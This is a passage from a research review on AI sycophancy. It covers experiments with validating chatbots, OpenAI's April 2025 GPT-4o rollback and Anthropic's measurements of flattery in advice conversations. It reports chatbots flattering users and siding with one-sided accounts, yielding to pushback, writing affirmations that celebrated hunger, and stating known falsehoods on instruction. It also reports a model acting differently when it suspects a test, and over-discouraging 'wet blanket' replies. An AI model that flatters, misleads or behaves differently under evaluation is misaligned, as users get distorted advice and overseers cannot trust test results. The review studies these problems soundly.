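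People who talked to validating chatbots also became more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. An agent that challenges someone's politics therefore starts at a disadvantage, because the person may see the challenge as a sign of the agent's own politics.

The third experiment separated validation from information by having chatbots validate or challenge people either with or without facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, the validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This matches Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which the choice of examples did more harm than praise did. Removing a chatbot's compliments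 but leaving its one-sided choice of facts might make it less pleasant without making its users' opinions less extreme.

### Experiments that found no hardening

Neither Naveed and Fain nor Sun and Wang found that agreement significantly changed people's opinions overall. Each experiment divided only about 200 people among four agents, too few to reliably detect a change as small as the one Rathje and colleagues measured.

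The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann studied 1,500 people in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, so sample size does not explain their result. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. People first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a standard chatbot, talked to one prompted to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

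The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to it than if they had no chat. The extra-sycophantic version weakened this convergence but did not drive people further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

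Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from the chatbot's information and allow for its usual bias. In support of this, people answered questions with a correct answer more accurately after talking to the standard chatbot. Weekly users of AI also converged more than less frequent users, perhaps because they had learned what to expect. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions a similar argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times*, that chatbots tend to move people towards mainstream and expert opinion.

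A family quarrel might not work the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote standard opening messages that described each task accurately to the chatbot. In a quarrel, the chatbot usually has only the user's account, which may leave out whatever the other person would have mentioned first. People also had plenty to learn from the chatbot about unfamiliar economic tasks. Someone who has argued about gun control for years may have less to learn, which could be why the validating chatbots hardened attitudes in one experiment but did not make choices diverge in the other.

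### Agreeing, and declining to disagree

A chatbot can also be sycophantic by refusing to take a position. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive sycophancy. Active sycophancy protects positive face by praising the user's choice and criticizing the alternatives, while passive sycophancy protects negative face by withholding any challenge and telling the user that whatever they choose is valid.

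They compared both with a neutral style that set out the advantages and disadvantages of every option. Thirty-one people in Korea discussed three dilemmas with GPT-4o, one in each style. In one dilemma, a friend has confessed to a crime that an innocent person is suspected of committing. In another, a friend is about to marry someone who has been unfaithful. The third involves a conflict between a sibling's failing business and a romantic relationship.

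People changed their choice in only 3 of the 93 conversations (3.2%). Their confidence in their choice rose by 9.0 points out of 100 after active sycophancy, 8.4 after passive sycophancy and 4.7 after the neutral style. They also rated their own thinking as more open-minded after the neutral conversations. On the dogmatism questions, for example, where a higher score means less dogmatic, they averaged 5.18 out of 7 after the neutral style, compared with 4.09 after active and 4.29 after passive sycophancy.

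The ratings of open-mindedness may partly reflect what the chatbots did. Someone who has just spent several minutes with an agent that lists both sides can reasonably say they considered both, whether or not the habit lasts. Because a dilemma of this kind has no right answer, a rise in confidence isn't necessarily a mistake. The interviews are more informative about how the two forms of sycophancy work. One participant said that after a few exchanges with the active style, "there was no need to talk anymore".

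Most people found the passive style insincere, as though the adviser had abandoned them, but some took its silence as approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues noticed the same thing when they tried neutral replies. An agent that avoids judgement to respect the user's freedom may therefore end up endorsing a choice it never examined.

Leaving the decision to the user is still reasonable when the values really conflict, and FIGS requires it. But the passive style offers nothing to help the user decide, and "whatever you choose is valid" is itself a judgement, often a false one. The neutral style also left the choice to the user, but first asked questions that gave them something to think about. People found these questions uncomfortable at first, and several later said that answering them had made their positions more developed. Those who had already made up their minds tended to want validation,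 while those who were unsure preferred to be challenged.

### Three weeks of affirmation

All these conversations were one-off, but Ibrahim's team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had none. The team chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that affirmation could do harm.

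The effects were small, and many of the expected ones did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming chatbot:

- were closer to being as willing to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale;
- rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70;
- spent about as much time with other people, and felt just as well understood by them;
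- showed no difference in intellectual humility, in certainty about their views or in how they rated themselves against the average person.

The last result seems to conflict with the inflated self-image that Rathje and colleagues found. They studied conversations about politics and measured the effect immediately after a single chat, so the boost may fade or depend on the subject.

How well people felt understood may explain the lower satisfaction. They felt 0.56 points less well understood by the neutral chatbot than by the people in their lives, but only 0.13 points less by the affirming chatbot, and a statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single affirming conversation led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss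 the matter further. For someone with a bad plan, missing a conversation with a friend who might have objected may do more harm than the chatbot's own advice.

The satisfaction finding was exploratory, though planned in advance. The group without a chatbot did not complete the weekly surveys in which people rated their social lives, so the result shows only a difference between two kinds of chatbot. It can't show whether people with the affirming chatbot were less satisfied than they would have been without one.

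### Whether people want more of it

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue that preferences like these give developers an incentive to leave sycophancy in place or increase it. There is better evidence for the incentive to leave it in place. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which was already sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas did no better than their baseline either. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies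 and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Current products may already be about as agreeable as most people like. If so, a company would lose little by not making its product more sycophantic, but might lose customers by making it less so.

### From intentions to behaviour

Most of these experiments measured only whether people said they intended to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring behaviour by examining letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number on a scale, but the letters were part of a survey, and nobody asked the other people in the real conflicts whether they had received an apology.

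Ratings and behaviour can also differ. In the three-week study, satisfaction with other people fell but time spent with them did not, and Ryu and colleagues found that confidence rose while choices stayed the same. Conlon and Schwardmann measured actual choices, but ones in which people had little personal history. A stronger test would assign people with a current dispute to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one or none, and ask both parties a month later what had happened.

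### Support for someone in distress

Someone whose partner has just left may need comfort before they can think about their own part in the breakup. Ryu and colleagues make this point and recommend that designers distinguish between validating feelings and validating choices. Affirming chatbots provide some of this comfort. Ibrahim's team had 391 people discuss a personal situation with an affirming or neutral chatbot. The affirming one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued, but about the same for practical information.

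Over three weeks, people felt better after conversations with the affirming chatbot, but their general emotional well-being did not differ from that of people who used the neutral or challenging ones. This is weak evidence against the value of comfort, because the participants were a cross-section of American adults, few of whom were likely to be in crisis, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues avoided upsetting conflicts.

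The comparison also did not separate comfort from agreement. To make the neutral chatbot, Ibrahim's team had the model delete validating language from its replies in a second pass, which could have removed sympathy for the user's feelings along with approval of their plans. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the support users felt depended on agreement. A chatbot that said "that sounds painful" and then questioned the plan might have provided most of that support.

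The experiment with imagined quarrels in *Science* hints that kindness can be separated from approval. A warm, human tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so it neither caused the harm nor prevented it. It did change how much they trusted the adviser. In the plainer style, the affirming reply scored 0.61 points higher than the disapproving one for moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill. In the warm style, the paper's estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.04. The margin of error is wide, and the participants were imagining someone else's quarrel, but criticism in a friend's tone seems to have reduced trust in the adviser much less than criticism in a machine's tone.

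## What happens in products people use

People who use a product choose the chatbot and the questions themselves, whereas in an experiment researchers decide who talks to which agent. Companies also keep most of the records of product use, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish, conversations people agree to share, and what users post in public.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the model's flattery, and some replies were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous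 version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours and removed everything the update had changed.

OpenAI explained the failure in two statements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, describes the training. The programmer Simon Willison called the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025).

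During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

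A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs data score it 2 points below. If the thumbs data have 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.4 points overall. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and strong optimisation can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour.

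OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither statement compares models trained with and without the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so that signal is a plausible but unproven cause. OpenAI also said that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

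### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The model generally did well on the automated tests, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A person asking for approval of a bad plan is not malicious, so these tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

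The trial with users also looked good, because they liked the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, which the update had also used to train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well in such a trial, so sycophancy could look like an improvement.

Some staff testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

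The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. That choice could help people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy it could choose a more flattering personality. In the experiment by Ibrahim's team, the affirming chatbot was the most popular of three.

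The episode shows that the public can notice an abrupt change within days. It is weaker evidence that people notice steady, moderate sycophancy, which most of the students in Bo's debugging experiment missed.

### Real requests for advice

OpenAI also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people use ChatGPT for personal advice. A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gave figures for Claude. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude had been sycophantic.

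Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the advice conversations, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of them, Claude agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

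Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice to pushback, which occurred in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But the extra pushback can explain very little of the difference. Six more conversations in a hundred, each with a 9-point higher risk, would raise the rate by about half a point, and the rate in relationship advice is 16 points above the overall rate. A more likely cause is that people tell only their side of the story, or pushback may work better when Claude has heard only one side.

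The 18% may also partly reflect the scoring. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, so Claude could fail in one more way in conversations that included a challenge.

The 9% figure depends on the grader. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of its verdicts, using conversations that users had given them permission to read. The two judges in EduFrameTrap disagreed widely about the same replies, so a different grader might have produced a very different rate. The logs also end when the conversation does, so Anthropic can't tell whether anyone followed Claude's advice. About 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals, but Anthropic can't tell whom people would have asked without Claude.

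### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training examples for later models, then tested those models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model received part of a conversation, with the earlier Claude's replies presented as its own, and had to continue it. The test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have already said. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the newer models also improved on other kinds of advice.

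In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 held that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training examples, because many things change between models. Another problem is that the conversations came from people who had pressed the feedback button, and Anthropic picked them because an earlier model had failed. If Opus 4.6 produced some of those failures, the selection would make it look worse than it usually is.

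Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The summary does not give the size of either change. Still, a developer that measures both behaviours can see when a reduction in sycophancy has come with over-correction.

Instructions from the company deploying a model can also make it less honest with users. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to and it judged the harm to be low. An AI tutor with a system prompt telling it never to discourage students might therefore agree with them more than tests without that prompt suggest, though Anthropic's finding does not cover that case.

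Tests are also becoming harder to interpret because models recognise them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum writer cheema, examines the safety report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, its score will understate how much it flatters customers. Logs of ordinary use largely avoid this problem, so there is good reason to keep measuring them.

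FIGS provides outside figures for recent OpenAI and Google models, but these can't be compared with Anthropic's 9% because FIGS's simulated users repeatedly press their case, while most people who ask Claude for advice never push back.

### What a chatbot remembers about its user

Most tests begin with an empty conversation, but people return to the same chatbot for months. To find out whether this matters, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversation histories for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student used one long conversation throughout and sent an average of 90 messages.

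The researchers then gave five models ten Reddit posts about everyday quarrels for which readers had blamed the poster. They reworded each post so that it could plausibly have come from any student and ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a program had extracted from the conversation. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

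| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

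In three models, a short summary of the student had a much larger effect than the full conversation. But only the summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. If so, designers could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction, which is easier than giving up memory.

Some of the effect of a long conversation has nothing to do with the user. When the researchers substituted unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. (Llama also produced nonsense with many of the long histories, and the researchers left those out.)

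Strictly, the changes in the table describe only the 8 of 38 students who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression let the effect of history vary with gender and politics. The differences between groups were not significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one. The histories were real, but the students hadn't asked these questions themselves, and commercial memory features may work differently from the researchers' version.

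Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror a user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. Students rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. The history made no significant difference on average, but it mattered when the model could work out the student's beliefs. Explanations written with the history scored higher when the student had called the model's description of their politics "very accurate" than when the model had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

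Some of this may come from students who rate everything highly. They would call the description accurate and the explanation close to their views, and the regression doesn't control for that tendency. If the mirroring is real, users would have trouble spotting it. The student stated no opinion in the question, and someone who reads about one immigration policy can't see which policy the chatbot would have explained to someone else.

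### Leading questions about treatment

Scripted tests assume that users hint at the answer they want, and in real health conversations many do. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, filtered two large public collections of chatbot logs down to about 11,000 conversations in which people sought health information. They looked for questions that name a treatment, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?", rather than questions like "What is the best drug for my condition?"

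About 23% of the messages that asked for treatment recommendations were leading in this way. Most leading questions are harmless, since the treatment may be a good one. Two clinicians read 75 of the leading messages, and one judged 26 to be asking about something inappropriate, such as the right dose of a herb that is not an accepted treatment, while the other judged 28 to be. Both flagged only 18 of the same messages. Their agreement was about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even experts differ on which hints a chatbot should resist. Counting only those 18, about one in twenty treatment messages was both leading and about something inappropriate.

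Paruchuri and colleagues studied the users' messages and did not measure how often the chatbots agreed, partly because many of the models were out of date. A simple count of agreement could mislead, as one case they describe shows. A parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home, and the chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions anyway.

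The people in these logs are not typical patients. Users may hold back when they know their messages will enter a public dataset, and some pretend to be doctors to get around a chatbot's restrictions. The researchers also kept only English conversations. The 23% figure suggests that leading questions are common, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how common they are in any current product.

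### How users detect and resist agreement

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 and read a selection of them closely to find recurring themes.

Many users recognised sycophancy by its stock phrases, such as an opening line that praises the question. Others devised tests much like the researchers'. One person with a start-up proposed business ideas they knew to be bad, and ChatGPT approved them all. Some reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, and some asked a rival chatbot the same question.

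People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the forum can show how users detect it but not how often they miss it. Posts are also unreliable about how particular versions of a model behaved. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account unless the user meant an earlier April version.

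Several of the users' remedies have support from controlled tests:

- Some ask neutral questions that give no hint of the answer they hope for. In Parikh's test, nearly every model agreed more often when the user stated a preference first.
- Some use a temporary chat, or a partner's account, so that the chatbot knows nothing about them. The results on memory profiles suggest that this could help, at least with some models.
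- Many write standing instructions that tell ChatGPT to challenge them. This can work, but in FIGS an instruction to put accuracy first also made some models cold, and Bhalla and Gligorić found that simply forbidding sycophancy was unreliable.

Other users skip the compliments and read the rest. This spares them some irritation, but they still get a one-sided choice of facts, which is the more serious problem: it hardened opinions more than praise did in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Many others look for a more neutral or direct chatbot, and often move to a competitor. Some stop using AI for personal matters.

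*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a second analysis of the same posts, concentrates on harm. When one user asked about a conflict with a colleague, ChatGPT confirmed every suspicion. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute. Another user worried about a mother who had become hostile to any disagreement after long use of ChatGPT. A commenter suggested typing in the opposite opinions to show her that ChatGPT endorsed those too, which is the same method ELEPHANT uses when it gives a model both sides of a quarrel.

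Some users have complained of the opposite, saying that ChatGPT insisted on a false statement and told them they had misunderstood it. Training a model to give in less often when users disagree could make this worse, and a test in which the user is always wrong would not reveal the problem.

### Complaints about colder models

Noshin and colleagues found that people often wanted an affirming chatbot when they were dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation. A self-described mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o, saying it told people that seeking support had taken courage and didn't just call them wonderful. The researchers also found that people complained when ChatGPT was cold.

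Noshin and Sultana quote a neurodivergent user who had relied on ChatGPT while recovering from a painful childhood and called it "mom". After an update, ChatGPT stopped giving the compliments that had countered the user's harsh view of themselves. Another user, who had health anxiety, had the opposite complaint about a newer model, ChatGPT 5. They said it agreed with everything and gave them illness statistics that fed their anxiety, without asking why they wanted them.

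One person missed encouragement, and the other wanted a chatbot that noticed their state of mind and held something back. Neither asked to be told that a false claim was true. A model could meet both wishes without endorsing mistakes, as FIGS's calibrated prompt showed in simulated conversations. The posts are therefore better evidence that people value warmth than that they value agreement.

These posts can't show how many people feel this way. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of discussions expressed positive feeling about sycophancy and 9.46% expressed negative feeling, but they did this by counting emotional words. Their search terms also included "letter", "press" and "attitude", which probably brought in many unrelated discussions. People who have just lost something they depended on also have more reason to post than people who never noticed the update.

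The account of the lost "mom" shows a harm that short experiments miss. A company that releases a flattering model and corrects it months later may take away support that someone has built a routine around. OpenAI reversed the April update within days, before most people could have come to rely on it.

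## Interface changes that make room for disagreement

People who want a chatbot to disagree with them mostly have to arrange it themselves. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied had ChatGPT write its own instructions for challenging them, and others told it to imitate a real person. An interface could do some of this for them without any change to the model. It can reword the user's message before the model answers, slow the exchange down, add a second voice that objects, or offer disagreement as an optional mode.

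### Turning statements into questions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, measured how the form of a message affects sycophancy. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine. They turned each question into ten messages that expressed a view for or against: plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that..."), convictions ("I am convinced that..."), and third-person versions of the beliefs and convictions ("The user believes that..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 messages, including the original questions, ten times, and two judge models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

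Models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions and markedly more when answering other messages. The paper puts the gap at 24 percentage points. On a 15-point scale, that would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1 when ten of every eleven messages expressed a view. Part of the gap also comes from the measure, because the judges looked for agreement with the user and a neutral question gives a model little to agree with. A stricter check would compare a model's answers to a claim and to its opposite, as ELEPHANT does with the two sides of a quarrel. The 440 messages would allow this because they include both versions of every claim.

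Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty, but models may be responding mainly to the fact that somebody holds the view. On the researchers' statistical scale, plain statements scored −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. Nearly all of the rise came between plain statements and beliefs, even though "I believe that pineapple is acceptable" is, if anything, less certain than "Pineapple is acceptable". First-person messages also produced more sycophancy than third-person ones (0.88 against 0.66).

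The remedy that follows from the main result is to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. For example, a user might write, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds." A system prompt tells the model to begin by repeating the message as a question without pronouns: "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" The model then answers that question instead of the original message. In another version, a separate model rewrites the message and passes on only the question.

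The paper's estimates imply that rewriting by a separate model cut the odds of exceeding any given sycophancy score by a factor of about 5.4. Rewriting by the same model cut them by a factor of 2.6, and telling the model not to be sycophantic cut them by a factor of 1.9. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than that instruction did. But Bhalla and Gligorić report in *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) that the instruction also made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus over-correct, so that they disagreed with users more than they did without it.

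Rewriting a claim as a question can go wrong in small ways. The paper gives ten examples. Five are negative claims, and three of these keep the "not" when rewritten. "Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time" becomes "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?" In ordinary English, that question invites the answer that he is.

A rewrite can also discard information the model needs. If a student tells a physics tutor that, according to a teacher, heavier objects always fall faster, rewriting the message as "Do heavier objects always fall faster?" removes only the appeal to the teacher. But if the student reports that a steel ball dropped from the school roof landed before a ping-pong ball, the same question leaves out evidence that should change the tutor's answer. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting may alter what people mean, especially when they write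 about their health, and suggest exempting conversations in which people want reassurance. They tested only single, invented messages about debatable matters, so they don't know whether the method works on factual mistakes or in long conversations.

In a plain-language summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* advises people to phrase their messages as questions. Parikh's test showed that adding a question mark is not enough if the message still states a preference. Koyuturk and colleagues trained people to leave assumptions out, but the training brought no extra improvement in their final rankings. An automatic rewrite at least doesn't require people to remember to rephrase their messages.

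### Slowing the exchange down

Designers add friction, meaning extra effort for the user, in the hope that people will think before they accept an answer. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots that add a step or a limit to every exchange. Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power, one with each of the six chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They rated how strongly they felt that each paragraph was their own, from 1 to 5. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00, and those written alone scored 2.71 points higher.

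| Design | What it does | Gain in ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replies only with questions that challenge the user's premises | +2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Requires at least 20 words and returns about half as many as the user wrote | +1.92 |
| Less is More | Gives one sentence per reply | +1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Hides the reply again after 15 seconds | +1.21 |
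| User Echo | Makes the user draft an answer before the model replies | +1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Shows the reply only while the user holds down four keys | +1.00 |

All the designs except User Echo also significantly improved people's recall of what they had written. After doing a set of sums as a distraction, people could reproduce 38% of the paragraph they had written with the ordinary chatbot, about 78% of the one written with Elenchus, and 88% of the one written alone. Chen and Gero suggest that User Echo fell short because the model could still supply finished prose once people had contributed an idea.

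All six designs raised workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. Elenchus and Think Multiplier took roughly twice its average of 3.15 minutes. Every design also took longer on average than writing without a chatbot, which gave the best recall and the strongest sense of ownership. People might therefore do better to write short opinion pieces without one. Friction makes more sense when the chatbot has information that the user lacks, which these tasks deliberately didn't require.

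People resented effort that seemed pointless. One described writing 100 words to get 50 back as "not a good trade-off". Another padded messages to Think Multiplier with strings of single letters, and a third pasted in the model's earlier replies. Even Elenchus annoyed a participant who had chosen a position and wanted evidence for it. When Chen and Gero asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted to switch between questions and direct help. ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, already lets students turn step-by-step help on and off.

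The study measured involvement, not sycophancy or the quality of people's arguments. Only Elenchus was built to challenge the user. User Echo could make sycophancy worse because it has people state a view and then has the model build on it, and that kind of input produced more sycophancy in the tests by Dubois and colleagues. A safer version would have the model write its own answer before it receives the user's draft, then show the two together.

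### An agent whose job is to object

Elenchus asks questions without taking a side, whereas a devil's advocate argues against whatever the user or group believes. People often do this job badly because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe and because their colleagues may dislike them for trying, but an AI agent has no standing in the group to lose.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a test by Chiang and colleagues in which groups made risk predictions while a language model argued against either an AI system's recommendation or the majority's opinion. Summarizing the study in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), Han and Martelaro write that the agent could improve decisions under the right conditions. Such an agent may also help people who hold a minority view. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical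 Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the agent showed that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member thought the group might as well save its energy if the outcome would be the same anyway.

An agent that always objects tells people no more about whether they are wrong than one that always agrees. Anyone who knows it was told to object can learn only from its reasons, so those reasons must be true. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to find the applicant the group prefers and make a strong case for a rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing any of the rival's attributes.

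Han and Martelaro studied a devil's advocate for work that has no correct answer. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The students drafted ideas on a digital whiteboard for 20 to 30 minutes, spent about 15 minutes on one of three activities, and then revised their proposals:

- One group reviewed its own work without help.
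- Another worked through a written guide to conflicts between the people a design affects.
- The third used an agent running on GPT-4.1, with instructions based on the same approach as the guide. It posted four objections on sticky notes, each from the point of view of someone affected, such as an older resident without a smartphone. Students could label the objections as useful or not, and mark parts of the design that they considered settled. The agent then posted four more.

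The researchers deliberately gave the agent an adversarial tone, because professional designers had told them that criticism needs bite.

| Per student, unless noted | Own review | Written guide | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas deleted (whole group) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
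| Changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The agent led students to edit and reconsider significantly more than reviewing on their own did, and some of the edits clearly responded to its objections. One student had proposed merging duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been wasted, so the student decided to add each person's name to the existing report. Another student dropped a plan to give more weight to active users' requests after the agent warned of a popularity contest.

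The advantage over the written guide is much less certain. According to the abstract, students with the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those with the guide, but the difference in ideas added was not significant, and the difference in deletions was a single idea. The paper also claims that students with the agent let go of most of their existing ideas, but by its own counts they deleted four and rewrote six of about 85. No independent judge rated the final designs, so the study shows that objections made students revise, but not that the revisions improved their work. A good checklist might do nearly as well, although the guide seemed to leave some students stuck, as three of the 15 who used it neither added nor revised an idea.

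Most students tolerated the objections well, labelling about half of them useful and a quarter not useful. They rated their enjoyment 5.13 out of 7, but one student felt discouraged because the agent seemed to criticise everything. Eleven of the 15 used the controls to protect ideas from further objections, and several of them protected their plans to use AI or a chatbot. Protecting ideas spares people from arguing about settled matters, but it also lets them silence criticism of the ideas they like most. Han and Martelaro also warn of false reassurance, because a design that survives invented objections has not yet been tested with real residents.

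### Speaking for people who are absent

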